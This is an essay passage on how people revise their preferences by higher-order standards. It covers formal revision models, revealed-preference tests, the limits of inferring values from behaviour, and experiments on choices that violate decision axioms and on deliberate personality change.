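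Sometimes the second preference does interfere. Suppose her original list also had eggs at the bottom, and her comparisons, from most to least important, were beef over fish, fish over beans and beans over eggs. If she comes to prefer eggs to beef, she keeps the first two comparisons and drops the third. If she also comes to prefer beans to beef, she can no longer keep fish over beans, but she can now keep beans over eggs. Haret and Wallner call two new preferences *coordinated* when the second doesn't block any combination of old comparisons in this way, and they apply the last two postulates only to coordinated preferences.

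With that restriction, they prove a representation theorem. A way of revising satisfies the postulates if and only if the procedure would produce it from some ranking of the direct comparisons.

The proof of the second half recovers the ranking by looking at which preferences a person gives up when she can't keep them all. If she prefers beef to fish and beans to eggs, and then comes to prefer fish to beans and eggs to beef, keeping both old preferences would complete a circle. If she gives up beans over eggs, that preference counts as no more important than beef over fish. Haret and Wallner show that these judgements of importance are transitive, so they form a ranking. They then show that the step-by-step procedure, run with this ranking, gives the same results as the original way of revising.

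### Where the meat-eater's wish fits in

The result gives one possible, precise meaning to revising by a higher-order preference. A person whose revisions satisfy the postulates behaves as if she ranked her comparisons, but she may never have thought about them.

Even if she does hold such a ranking, it differs from the wish this story began with. Her wish to prefer vegetables to meat compares a preference with its opposite. The ranking in the theorem compares her preference for beef over fish with her preference for fish over beans. These are about different pairs of dishes and were compatible until she acquired the new preference. The ranking determines which of her other preferences must give way to a change, but something else must first determine that there will be a change.

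Haret and Wallner's model does have a place for her wish, as the new preference *o*. They suggest that *o* often stands for a second-order preference, such as a commitment or a moral rule, while π stands for what the person is inclined to like. The first postulate requires the person always to accept *o*, so a smoker who wished not to want cigarettes would stop wanting them at once. An advertisement and a moral conviction also have the same effect in the model if they supply the same *o*. Haret and Wallner deliberately leave aside where the new preference comes from, which is reasonable for a theory of resolving conflicts, but it means the model doesn't cover when a person should change or which influences she should resist.

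### One criterion or a new one every year?

A person who revises by a criterion she holds should presumably use the same one next year, unless the criterion has changed too. The theorem doesn't require this. It gives each initial ranking π its own ranking of comparisons, and each postulate concerns revisions of a single π, so the ranking of comparisons she uses when she prefers beef need not be related to the one she uses when she prefers beans.

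A small example shows how much freedom this leaves. The meat-eater starts with beef, fish, beans, and every January she comes to accept one new preference:

- In the first year it is beans over beef. She keeps beef over fish, and her ranking becomes beans, beef, fish.
- In the second year it is fish over beans. She keeps beans over beef, and her ranking becomes fish, beans, beef.
- In the third year it is beef over fish. She keeps fish over beans, and is back at beef, fish, beans.

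The procedure allows each step. But in the first year she treats beef over fish as more important than fish over beans. In the second she treats beans over beef as more important than beef over fish, and in the third she treats fish over beans as more important than beans over beef. These judgements form a cycle, so no single ranking of comparisons could have guided all three revisions.

She is consistent, however, in that every year she keeps whichever comparison is at the top of her current list. Haret and Wallner call this rule lexicographic and offer it as an example of their approach. The rule is stable, but it refers only to positions in a list, and a butcher and a vegetarian could both follow it, so it is hard to see it as a standard for what to like.

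The theorem does not require even this much regularity. Three dishes have six possible orders, and each order has two direct comparisons. Leaving out ties, there are 2⁶ = 64 ways of deciding which of the two is more important in each order. The theorem allows all 64, but only 36 of them could come from one fixed ranking of comparisons. If a postulate requiring a fixed ranking were added, the mathematics would describe something closer to a criterion that a person holds over time, and her revisions could conflict with it.

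### Revising a second time

An earlier obstacle is that the procedure may return something it can't take as input. It starts from alternatives ranked in a single line. If the meat-eater ranks beef, fish, beans and eggs in that order, accepts beans over beef, and finds the two contested comparisons equally important, she has no view on how fish compares with beef or beans. Her preferences now form a partial order, in which some pairs have no ranking, so she can't read off the neighbours whose comparisons the next revision would need. Haret and Wallner say that this makes it unclear whether a person can repeat the operation, and they leave revision of partial orders in general to future work.

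For now, their remedy is to forbid ties in the ranking of comparisons, which they say makes the output a single line again. This resolves the tie in the canteen, but not every case. Suppose the meat-eater ranks beef over fish and fish over beans, then comes to prefer beans to fish. She has to drop her preference for fish over beans but can keep the one for beef over fish. She had inferred her preference for beef over beans from those two comparisons, and one of them is now gone. The first postulate allows her to use only direct comparisons, so she no longer has a view about beef and beans, although nothing has cast doubt on her old one.

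The natural answer is the ranking beef, beans, fish. In one of their worked examples, Haret and Wallner keep an inferred comparison of this kind when nothing contradicts it, but their first postulate, taken literally, rules that out. The definitions seem to need some repair before the version without ties can always return a complete ranking.

Other rules avoid this problem. Souza, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *A Dynamic Preference Logic for reasoning about Agent Programming*, use an operation called radical upgrade. Given a ranking of possible situations and a statement, it moves every situation where the statement is true above every situation where it is false, and keeps the order within each group. Suppose the meat-eater ranks beef first, then fish, then beans. Upgrading by "no animal died for this meal" gives her beans, beef, fish. Upgrading that ranking by "no cow died for this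 meal" gives her beans, fish, beef, the order that Haret and Wallner's procedure could not give her in one step. The result is always the same kind of ranking as the one she started with, so she can repeat the operation as many times as she likes.

The drawback is that the latest statement always overrides everything before it. She cannot protect an old preference that matters to her or reject a new statement. If the next statement were "this meal comes from the new burger place", she would rank a burger first.

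## Could anyone tell from a person's choices that they follow such a criterion?

Someone who has lunch with the meat-eater every day sees what she orders, but not the standard by which she revises her tastes. In revealed preference theory, economists infer people's preferences from their choices, but they have mostly assumed that those preferences stay the same. If following a criterion ruled out some sequences of lunches, her companion could check whether she followed one without relying on what she says about herself. In *Revealed deliberate preference change*, Boissonnet, Ghersengorin and Gleyze (2023) prove that following a criterion does rule out some sequences of choices, provided the observer can make several assumptions about the person choosing.

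### Choosing for reasons

Their model builds on Dietrich and List (2009), who wanted to connect the formal theory of rational choice, which left out reasons, with the philosophy of reasons, which seldom used formal models. In their account, a person's preferences depend on which reasons motivate her and on a "weighing relation" that compares combinations of reasons. The meat-eater might weigh good taste against an animal's suffering the same way all her life and still change what she eats, because the suffering didn't motivate her at twenty and did at thirty. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, accordingly argue that some preferences change because certain properties of the options become salient to a person.

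This doesn't explain why she started to count suffering. A film might simply have made it vivid. Boissonnet and colleagues add a step in which she decides whether to count it by ranking the possible sets of considerations, and they call this ranking a meta-preference. Each set leads to its own ranking of the dishes, so in effect she is ranking rankings, as Sen proposed.

### Five dishes and three attributes

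Suppose a canteen serves five dishes. A dish may be tasty, it may be cheap, and an animal may have suffered for it. At any time, some of these attributes are relevant to the meat-eater and she ignores the rest. She compares the dishes by their relevant attributes, using a fixed ranking of attribute combinations that Boissonnet and colleagues call the attribute ordering. To keep the example simple, suppose she ranks by points. A dish gets 2 points for good taste, 1 for a low price, minus 3 for suffering, and nothing for an attribute she ignores.

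| Dish | Counting taste only | Taste and suffering | Taste and price | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamb stew (tasty, expensive, an animal suffered) | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Sausages (tasty, cheap, an animal suffered) | 2 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| Mushroom pie (tasty, expensive) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Lentil curry (tasty, cheap) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Vegetable stew (bland, cheap) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Her companion can infer from her preferences which attributes are relevant to her. Lamb stew and mushroom pie differ only in suffering, so if she prefers the pie, suffering must be relevant to her. If she doesn't mind which she gets, there is no evidence that it is.

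From one year to the next, some attributes come to her notice through reading, conversation or her own thinking. She can make each of these relevant or irrelevant, but the others stay as they were. If *M* is the set of attributes she counts now and *A* is the set that has come to her notice, she can reach

*R*(*M*, *A*) = all the sets that agree with *M* on every attribute outside *A*.

She adopts whichever of these her meta-preference ranks highest. If she counts only taste and then sees a film about a slaughterhouse, she can add suffering or keep counting only taste, but she can't start counting price. Without a restriction like this, she would adopt her favourite set immediately and never change again.

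### Histories that fit and histories that don't

Here are three ways her next two years might go if she begins by counting only taste:

1. She adds suffering in the second year. In the third she drops it and adds price.
2. She adds suffering in the second year and drops it in the third. Nothing else changes.
3. She adds suffering and price together in the second year, and drops price in the third.

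The first history fits the model. The film could have brought suffering to her notice, and a rent increase could then have made her reconsider everything about how she buys food, including whether to count animal suffering. She would rather count taste and price than taste and suffering, and taste and suffering than taste alone. She can consistently stop counting suffering, because counting price was not yet an option when she started.

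The second history refutes the model. When she began counting suffering, she must have preferred counting it to ignoring it. When she stopped a year later and changed nothing else, she must have preferred ignoring it, and no stable ranking contains both preferences.

The third history also refutes it, although she never returns to an earlier position. She added both attributes in the second year, so she must have noticed both and could have added suffering alone. She chose to count all three instead, then a year later switched to the option she had passed over. The example comes from an early draft in which Boissonnet and colleagues show that a ban on repeated positions would be too weak a test.

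The reasoning is the same in all three cases. She could always have stayed where she was, so every set she moves to must rank above the one she leaves. She therefore can't later move to a set she could have reached earlier and turned down.

### What the theorem proves

Boissonnet and colleagues turn this into two axioms about observed preferences. The first expresses a principle of sufficient reason: her ranking of the dishes changes only when some attribute becomes relevant or irrelevant. More exactly, if we leave out the attributes she ignores in each year, and one dish looks to her this year as another did in an earlier year, she must rank it the same way. In a year when she counts only taste, lamb stew is a tasty dish. In a year when she also counts suffering, mushroom pie is a tasty dish for which no animal suffered, and the axiom treats the two as equivalent. If she preferred the lamb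 to vegetable stew in the first of those years, she must prefer the pie to vegetable stew in the second.

The second axiom, *acyclicity*, expresses a principle of deliberation. It concerns the sets of attributes she counts in any given year, the next year, and any later year. If the third set differs from the second, the difference must include an attribute that she neither added nor dropped between the first and the second. This excludes histories 2 and 3.

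Boissonnet and colleagues prove that her preferences satisfy both axioms if and only if some attribute ordering, meta-preference and sequence of attributes she notices would together produce them. To prove that the axioms are sufficient, they construct a meta-preference from her history. They assume that she noticed exactly the attributes she changed, and rank each set she adopted above every other set she could have reached by then. Acyclicity guarantees that these comparisons never conflict, and the remaining sets can be ranked in any order. The attribute ordering may still contain cycles, and to exclude them they need a stronger version of the first axiom that compares chains of several years.

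In the canteen, three attributes make eight possible sets of considerations, so there are 8³ = 512 possible histories over three years. Acyclicity allows 360 of them, or about 70%. Over four years it allows 1,568 of 4,096, or about 38%. Someone who chose her set each January by rolling an eight-sided die would therefore probably pass the acyclicity test after three years, but her chance of passing would fall with each further year. If she passes, we still learn little about which meta-preference she has, because 5,040 of the 40,320 possible rankings of the eight sets are compatible with history 1.

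### Noticing things in a different order

The meat-eater has a brother who shares her points system and her meta-preference. They both rank taste and price highest, followed by taste and suffering, then all three, and taste alone last. They both begin with taste alone.

She notices suffering first and adds it. When she later notices price, she leaves it out because she ranks counting all three considerations below counting the two she already has. Her brother notices price first and adds it. When he later learns about the suffering, he leaves it out for the same reason. She ends up ranking sausages joint last and he ranks them joint first, although they have noticed the same things and agree about which considerations it is best to count.

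Boissonnet and colleagues use this feature of the model to explain how identical voters can become polarised. They consider a special case in which people count whatever makes their best available option look better. Suppose that strong convictions earn a conservative candidate 9 points and her rival 4, while corruption costs the conservative 6 and honesty earns the rival 1. One voter first watches a debate, which reveals the candidates' convictions, and supports the conservative. He later hears about the corruption but ignores it, because if he counted it, his best option would be the rival at 5 points instead of the conservative at 9. Another voter hears about the corruption first, when she has no other basis for comparing the candidates, and decides to count it. After the debate she supports the rival by 5 points to 3.

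These results depend on what people can reconsider. Once the meat-eater notices price, she can no longer reconsider suffering. If she could reconsider everything she had ever noticed, she would switch to taste and price and agree with her brother. Boissonnet and colleagues defend the restriction on the grounds that people may not keep track of everything they have been aware of, but they accept that this is an empirical question. The siblings therefore diverge because of limited attention as well as the meta-preference.

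### What the observer has to know already

The test needs a lot of data. In their early draft, Boissonnet and colleagues assume that the observer sees what the person would choose from every possible menu in every period. Five dishes make 26 menus of two or more, and twenty dishes make over a million. The later version requires only a complete ranking in each period. For twenty dishes, that means 190 comparisons, all made before her preferences change again. The observer also has to know when she is indifferent, because ordering the pie once doesn't show that she prefers it to the curry.

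The observer must also have the right list of attributes. A person who always ignores suffering at her mother's table and always counts it elsewhere could produce history 2 without changing, if her companion saw her at her mother's in the first and third years and in the canteen in the second. An observer who left the setting off the list would mistake this stable pattern for an inconsistent revision. Dietrich and List (2013) allow for such cases in *Reason-Based Rationalization* by letting people care about different properties in different contexts, and about properties of the context itself.

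But adding attributes can make the test too easy to pass. An observer could claim that a new attribute became relevant to her every year but never affected her choices because she was indifferent to it. Every later set would then include something new, so no history could violate acyclicity. The same triviality arises when a theorist picks a criterion after the fact. Boissonnet and colleagues advise researchers to commit to a list of attributes before seeing any choices. They also give a further axiom, under which people are indifferent between two options only if the options share all their relevant attributes.

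That axiom has a drawback, because a person can consider something relevant and still be indifferent to it. Boissonnet and colleagues describe two employers who are both indifferent between Black and non-Black candidates. The first considers race but thinks it makes no difference to productivity, while the second refuses on principle to consider it. Nobody could tell them apart by whom they hire until both employers learned of an affirmative action policy. The first might then start to favour Black candidates, and the second might not.

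The fixed attribute ordering is the assumption that fits the meat-eater's story least well, because by the end she no longer likes the smell of lamb. In the model she could stop counting the flavour of lamb, which would make her indifferent to it, but she couldn't come to dislike a flavour she used to like unless some other attribute accounted for the difference. Boissonnet and colleagues reply that if people's attitudes to attributes could change as well, almost any sequence of choices would fit the model. That is a good reason to fix the ordering in a test, but it leaves the model able to describe how she came to take animals into account and not how her taste for lamb faded.

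### Passing without a criterion, and failing with one

Even if her choices pass the test, the theorem shows only that she chooses as if she followed such a criterion. Boissonnet and colleagues call the meta-preference "a purely behavioral object" and regard any further interpretation as speculative. The meta-preference could represent her moral values, the norms of the people around her, or a habit of ignoring whatever would make her meal less enjoyable.

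She would pass the test even in the version where a stomach illness put her off lamb, because a single change in preferences cannot violate acyclicity. A conformist whose friends took up a new worry every year, and never dropped one, would also pass. Boissonnet and colleagues list conformism among the standard examples of change without deliberation, but their test detects it only when it makes a person reverse an earlier change.

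A thoughtful person can also fail the test. Imagine that the meat-eater decides to count suffering, lives by that for a year, finds that she is hungry and miserable, and gives it up, as in history 2. She might have judged both changes by the same standard and learned in between how the first would affect her. The model holds beliefs fixed, so it leaves out such learning, although Boissonnet and colleagues intend it to work alongside a theory of changing beliefs. Without a separate record of what she learned, an observer would conclude that she has no stable meta-preference.

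### Preferences or irrationality?

So far the observer has assumed that the meat-eater orders what she prefers, but she might order lamb out of habit or weakness. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we can learn from someone's behaviour when we don't know how rational she is. They are interested in inverse reinforcement learning, a method by which AI systems infer what people want by watching them.

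They describe a person with two components. A reward function *R* scores each action in each situation by how much she wants it. A planner *p* turns the reward function into behaviour, and includes all her biases and limitations. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour π, and looks for a pair such that

*p*(*R*) = π.

For any reward function, there is a planner that turns it into a person's policy π, namely the planner that produces π regardless of the reward. So her behaviour alone can't rule out any account of what she wants. More data wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what she would do in every situation. A situation can include her whole past, so the result also covers behaviour that changes over the years.

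Scientists often choose between explanations that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate the explanation. They then construct three absurd explanations that would fit the meat-eater or anyone else:

- She wants nothing, and just happens to behave as she does.
- She wants to do exactly what she does in every situation, and always succeeds.
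- She wants to avoid exactly what she does in every situation, and always fails.

A few lines of code can turn a description of her behaviour into any of these explanations. Every explanation has to reproduce her behaviour, so none can be much shorter than that description. The absurd explanations are therefore among the simplest available.

Most people would say that she cares about animals but gives in when she smells lamb. A program that made this explanation precise would have to specify how strongly the smell affects her, and when. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to account for why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They conclude that reasonable explanations are probably much longer than the absurd ones, but this is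 a conjecture supported by examples.

They do prove that every explanation has a counterpart of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite and plans in the opposite way. The proof assumes a "reasonable" programming language, since a contrived enough one could make any explanation short. Under that assumption, simplicity can't distinguish a woman who loves lamb from one who hates it and always acts against her wishes.

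### Why both results can be true

Boissonnet and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the planner in advance. They assume that the person's choices in each period reveal her preferences, and that between periods she moves to the best set she can reach. They also fix the attribute ordering. An observer who accepts these assumptions can use the person's choices to refute the claim that she has a stable meta-preference. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that choices could never justify accepting these assumptions. They call such assumptions "normative" because they concern what counts as rational behaviour and which values are likely.

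In the canteen example too, we can reverse the meat-eater's attribute ordering and her meta-preference, and suppose that she always picks the worst dish on offer and always moves to the worst set of considerations she can reach. She would make exactly the same choices and satisfy both axioms. It is far-fetched that she always picks the worst dish, but less so that she moves to worse sets of considerations. In history 1 she stopped counting suffering when her rent went up. The model represents this as an improvement by her own standards, but she might call it a lapse. Her choices don't reveal which direction she considers better, so they don't reveal her revision criterion.

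Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People constantly judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't derive from behaviour alone. A small set of these assumptions, together with enough data, might be enough to solve the problem.

### Looking for better evidence

The 2023 model does not seem to have been tested experimentally. An experimenter could make such a test more demanding by controlling what people notice. Boissonnet and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for an observer who knows which attributes a person noticed as well as what she chose. Suppose the film about the slaughterhouse had also dealt with the price of meat. The meat-eater could then have added price in the second year, but she added only suffering. If she switched from suffering to price in the third year, as in history 1,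 she would be moving to a set she had already turned down. So a history can pass the test when the observer sees only her choices, but fail it when the observer also knows what she noticed.

Ji looks instead for choices that outcomes alone couldn't explain. Suppose a man must divide money between himself and a stranger. He expects to be selfish but would like to be fair, so he feels proud when he picks a fair division over one that favours him. Now add a division that gives both of them more. Picking it requires no sacrifice, so he has nothing to be proud of, and he may prefer not to have the option. Ji argues that standard models of temptation can't explain why someone would remove the best outcome from his own options, and that doing so would be evidence of a preference about preferences. This evidence would concern only the preference he has now, and would leave open whether it ever changes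 what he wants.

In another of Ji's designs, the stranger chooses who will divide the money after seeing how each candidate has divided money before. He is choosing among other people's preferences, so the design can test Ji's axioms directly. But he may want a generous person only because he would get more money, so his choice is no evidence of what he would like his own preferences to be.

The alternative is to ask people. Ferreira, in *Which choices merit deference*, argues that what people say about their choices can help to identify which ones match their own judgement of what is good for them. A woman who took a chocolate bar instead of an apple could say whether she stands by it. The meat-eater could say whether giving up on the animals was progress or a lapse, which her lunches don't show. However, Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values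 can change even with the order of the questions. The meat-eater might answer differently if an interviewer asked about her rent before asking about the animals.

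## Do people in experiments revise their preferences by standards they accept?

An experimenter can ask people which standards they accept, show them that one of their choices breaks such a standard, and see what they change. Economists and psychologists have run experiments like this since the 1960s, nearly always with gambles for money. Choosing between gambles is very different from everyday choices such as what to eat, but the standards for it are exact, so there is little room to argue about whether a choice breaks one.

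### Savage's second thoughts

In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais presented the American statistician Leonard Savage with two choices much like these, in which one of a hundred numbered tickets decides the prize:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe option | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, risky option | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
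| Second choice, safe option | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Second choice, risky option | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option a person takes. The sure-thing principle, an axiom of Savage's theory of rational choice, implies that such tickets should make no difference. Without them the two choices are identical, so anyone who takes the safe option in the first should also take it in the second. Many people instead take the certain million in the first and the risky option in the second. Savage initially did too, but on reflection he changed his answers to fit the axiom, and later wrote that he had "corrected an error."

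This looks like a clear case of governed change. Savage held the standard before he met the problem, noticed the conflict and gave up the preference. But unlike most people, he was defending his own theory. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, also argue that the fact that he corrected himself does not show that scientists can identify errors in other people's preferences.

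Philippe Mongin (2019) describes early tests of whether other people would do as Savage did. In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon gave 38 business people problems of this sort, showed them written arguments on both sides, and then interviewed them. By the end, more of them agreed with the axioms. However, they could easily have taken the expert interviewer's explanations as advice.

In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky therefore replaced the interview with a second round of choices. Their 29 participants chose, read an argument against their choice, and chose again. In the final round, 17 of the 29 still made the choices Allais expected, which violate Savage's axiom. The stakes were imaginary and the group was small, but the result gives little support to the idea that people drop a preference as soon as they understand the principle it violates.

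Slovic and Tversky then had 39 other people rate the arguments first and choose afterwards. The ratings tended to favour Allais, but the choices clearly fitted Savage's theory, so it seems people can approve of one standard and soon afterwards choose by another. In 1979, MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson found a similar mismatch when they asked 19 people to rate general rules of choice from 0 to 10. Ten of them always chose as standard theory requires on problems like those in the table, but on average those ten rated the theory's rules lower than a rule of preferring certainty.

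Economists in Osnabrück later repeated Slovic and Tversky's first test with 147 volunteers and real payments. At first, 60 people broke the sure-thing principle and 87 respected it. The 60 then read a defence of the principle, and 32 of them changed their choices to comply. The 87 read a defence of Allais's position against the principle, and 33 of them changed their choices to break it, so the number of people breaking it went from 60 to 61.

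The arguments changed choices, but about as many people moved away from the axiom as towards it. It is hard to tell whether the 65 who switched were applying a standard they already held. Some may have recognised their own view in the argument, while others may have picked up a view from it, like the person in Armstrong's story who follows whichever philosopher she meets first. To distinguish the two, an experimenter needs to know what people accepted before anyone argued with them.

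### Choosing the rule first

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, which rules they wanted their choices to obey. They asked this before showing them any particular gamble. Coloured circles stood for gambles, and a rule might read "if you choose blue over orange and orange over green, we choose blue over green for you".

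Participants had a reason to answer honestly, because at the end the experimenters paid each of them for one randomly selected decision. If that decision was about a rule the participant had accepted, the experimenters used the rule to make a choice for her and gave her the result. If she had rejected the rule, she made the choice herself. Someone who wanted to follow a rule only some of the time was therefore better off rejecting it.

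The experimenters offered participants six standard axioms, mixed with their opposites (such as "if you choose blue over orange and orange over green, we choose green over blue") and some meaningless rules. On average, participants accepted the axioms about 85% of the time and their opposites about 10%. So most participants seem to have held revision criteria, at least for gambles, before any conflict came up.

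Participants then made 33 choices, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked from earlier research because people often break the axioms in them. People who had accepted an axiom were not noticeably more likely to follow it. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had refused it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Finally, whenever someone had broken a rule she had accepted, she saw the rule and her choices side by side. She could change her choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything alone. This table gives the results as percentages of violations:

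| Rule the person had accepted | Violations | Changed the choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Changed neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: if you choose A over B once, always do | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives: if you choose A from A, B and C, choose it from A and B | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity: if you choose A over B and B over C, choose A over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
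| Branch independence: swapping a part that two gambles share should not change your choice | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence: if you choose A over B, do so when each is mixed with the same third gamble | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance: choose the gamble with the better chances of higher prizes | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| The opposite rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

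In the remaining cases people changed both, or changed their choices and still broke the rule.

When people changed either their choice or their acceptance of the rule, they usually changed the choice. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the person's own standards. But the 47% depends on the mix of gambles, because four in ten of the violations concerned dominance, where people changed their choices least often. More people had accepted dominance than any other axiom, so a rule's popularity doesn't predict how readily people will revise their choices to follow it.

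In more than a third of cases, people saw that they had broken a rule they accepted and left the conflict unresolved. Some may have been tired. Participants left 31% of conflicts unresolved the first time they met one for a given rule and 40% the last time, though that difference could be chance. In another version of the experiment, rejecting a rule cost a dollar, so people accepted more rules and faced more conflicts. In that version, the share left unresolved rose from 33% the first time to 65% the last. People may need some spare attention to revise their preferences by a standard they accept.

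### Would people obey a silly rule too?

Participants might have changed their choices to avoid looking inconsistent after an experimenter pointed out the inconsistency. The opposite rules give a rough measure of this pressure. Participants who had accepted one of these silly rules and then broken it saw the same kind of screen, with the same neutral wording. They changed their choices to follow the rule in 20% of cases, compared with 47% for the real axioms.

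People who accept the opposite of an axiom might be unusual, so Nielsen and Rehbeck separately analysed those who had accepted both an axiom and its opposite. When their choices conflicted with the axiom, these people changed them 40% of the time, compared with 19% when their choices conflicted with the opposite. A wish to look consistent therefore seems to explain some, but not all, of the revisions in the laboratory.

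The online version of the experiment gives weaker evidence that people revise their choices by a standard they hold. Nielsen and Rehbeck recruited 500 people and concentrated on independence, which is closely related to Savage's principle. People who broke independence after accepting it changed their choices to fit it in 31% of cases. The figure was also 31% for people who accepted and then broke the opposite of independence, and the rest of the pattern hardly differed. The first figure is hard to take as evidence of a held standard without some explanation of the second.

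Inattention may be part of the explanation, since participants who understood the instructions less well were more likely to accept the silly rule. Online participants also took a test of reflection, made up of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Among people who broke independence, 36% of those with below-average scores changed their gambles and 17% dropped the rule. Of those with above-average scores, 27% changed their gambles and 30% dropped the rule. If careful thought were the main reason people revise a choice to fit an axiom, we might expect higher scorers to change their gambles more often and drop the rule less often.

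One participant said afterwards that she had the most difficulty with the choices that broke the rule, and that she changed them all to follow it. A standard could plausibly work this way, with little force against a strong preference but enough to settle the matter when a person hardly knows what she prefers. The meat-eater's wish would then determine her choice when lamb and beans both appealed to her, but not when she strongly wanted the lamb.

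Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data and ran a new 451-person experiment focused on irrelevant alternatives. They confirm that people want to follow the six axioms. But they find good evidence that people see violations as mistakes for only two of them, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. They suggest the other four may be too complicated for people to recognise a violation even when someone points it out.

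It is surprising that their short list leaves out Consistency, which has the highest figure in the table. But there were only seven violations of its opposite to compare it with, so we can't tell much from the original data about how often people would have changed their choices to fit any rule at all.

### When breaking the rule has a point

Someone may also break an axiom for a reason she endorses. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two gambles whose prizes depend on the same random number. Both pay €30 with a 20% chance, but the first pays €9 with a 42% chance and the second with only a 38% chance. The first is therefore better by the dominance rule. But 20% of the time, the first gamble pays nothing when the second would have paid €30, so someone who hates regret may prefer the second.

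Herweg and colleagues thought Nielsen and Rehbeck's design had favoured the axioms, because the absurd rules beside them made them look especially sensible and only people who had accepted an axiom could revise their choices. In their experiment at the University of Bonn, they left out the absurd rules, called the axioms "choice assistants", and showed 237 people how the prizes in each pair of gambles were linked. Participants then reviewed all their choices, including those that broke no rule and those that broke a rule they had rejected.

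Participants accepted the axioms less often than in Ohio. The rates were 83% for dominance, 68% for transitivity, 54% for consistency and 40% for branch independence. As in Ohio, people who had accepted an axiom broke it about as often as people who hadn't (41% and 39%).

Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the axiom and no longer breaking it, and as intentional if she ended up rejecting the axiom and still breaking it. Of the violations that fit either definition, about 70% were intentional. When they showed another 112 people the gambles in Nielsen and Rehbeck's plainer format, nobody broke the dominance axiom, but intentional violations still far outnumbered mistakes for the other three axioms.

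That finding may not reverse the earlier result, though it appears to. A person who never accepted transitivity and keeps violating it hasn't failed to revise by her own standards. She might also have left her choices unchanged at the review because she was bored. The people who accepted the axiom at the start matter most for the claim that people's criteria govern their changes. Herweg and colleagues report results for this group separately to see how much the choice of sample affected the conclusion.

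In that group, an "intentional" violator is someone who gave up a rule she had accepted and kept the choice that broke it. For dominance, 13% of the clear cases fit this description, and in the other 87% people changed their choices. For transitivity and consistency the figure is a little under half, and for branch independence it is 62.5%, but none of these three figures is clearly different from 50%.

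It seems that when a preference conflicts with a principle people accept, they can revise either one. This fits the coherentists' account of reflection, in which a liking can count against a principle, better than a hierarchy in which the principle always takes priority. It also makes it hard to write the principle into a revision procedure as a fixed part, since many of these participants changed it within ninety minutes.

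Herweg and colleagues could classify only 34% of participants as treating all their axiom violations as mistakes or all of them as intentional. Another 11% never violated an axiom. The remaining 55% did something ambiguous at least once, or corrected one violation and stood by another. If each of them was following a single procedure, it was more complicated than always obeying the axioms or always standing by their choices.

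People may also revise their choices without anyone stating a principle. Herweg and colleagues summarise experiments in which people faced the same gambles again or could change their answers. Their later answers tended to fit standard theory better than their first ones. The same happened when people answered two versions of a choice separately, one simple and one broken into stages, and later saw both together. On average, they brought their answers into line with the independence axiom.

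Pressure from a stated rule can't explain those revisions, which is a point in favour of the axioms. But people may just make fewer mistakes when they look again. If someone misreads a gamble and then corrects her mistake, her choices fit the axioms better even though she hasn't applied one.

### Wanting to be a different sort of person

Revising a gamble takes a minute, but the meat-eater's tastes took years to change, so research on personality traits comes closer to her case. A trait is a lasting tendency in how someone thinks, feels and behaves, such as being outgoing or organised. Many people would like to change one of their traits. For example, a shy man who wishes he enjoyed parties has something very like a higher-order preference.

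In 2015 Nathan Hudson and Chris Fraley published two studies that each followed students for about four months. At the start, the students said which traits they wanted to change. Those who wanted to become more outgoing, for instance, tended over time to describe themselves as more outgoing and to report more outgoing behaviour. Hudson and Fraley also randomly assigned some students to receive help. One kind of help made no difference, but the other, which taught students to turn a vague goal into a specific plan such as "if I'm in a café, I'll talk to the person next to me", sped up the change.

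People who want to be outgoing may start to describe themselves that way before anything else about them changes, so in a 2021 study Mirjam Stieger and colleagues also asked friends and relatives about the participants. Each participant picked a trait to raise or lower, then spent three months with a smartphone app that coached them towards that goal. A comparison group waited a month before starting.

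Participants reported changing in the direction they had chosen, and changing more than people still waiting for the coaching. Friends and relatives also noticed the change when the goal was to raise a trait, but not reliably when it was to lower one. The changes were still present three months after the coaching ended.

This is some of the best evidence for governance because it compares people with opposite criteria. Those who wanted more of a trait and those who wanted less of it reported changes in opposite directions. The two groups also got different coaching, but they got it because they wanted different things. In much the same way, the meat-eater's wish led her to learn to cook beans.

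Still, nobody assigned the wishes at random. People may choose goals they already feel themselves moving towards, and a student who arrives at university wanting more friends might well become more outgoing even without the wish. The random assignment of coaching shows only that coaching helps willing people. A trait is also broader than a preference, so someone can learn to talk to strangers in cafés and still dislike doing it.

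Each of these people was also pursuing a particular change over months. A person can fail Boissonnet and colleagues' test for choices only after changing at least twice. In the gambling experiments, each person faced several conflicts, but all within an hour or two. So we don't know whether a person who has changed in the way she wanted would judge her next change, five years later, by the same standard.

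### Defending answers they never gave

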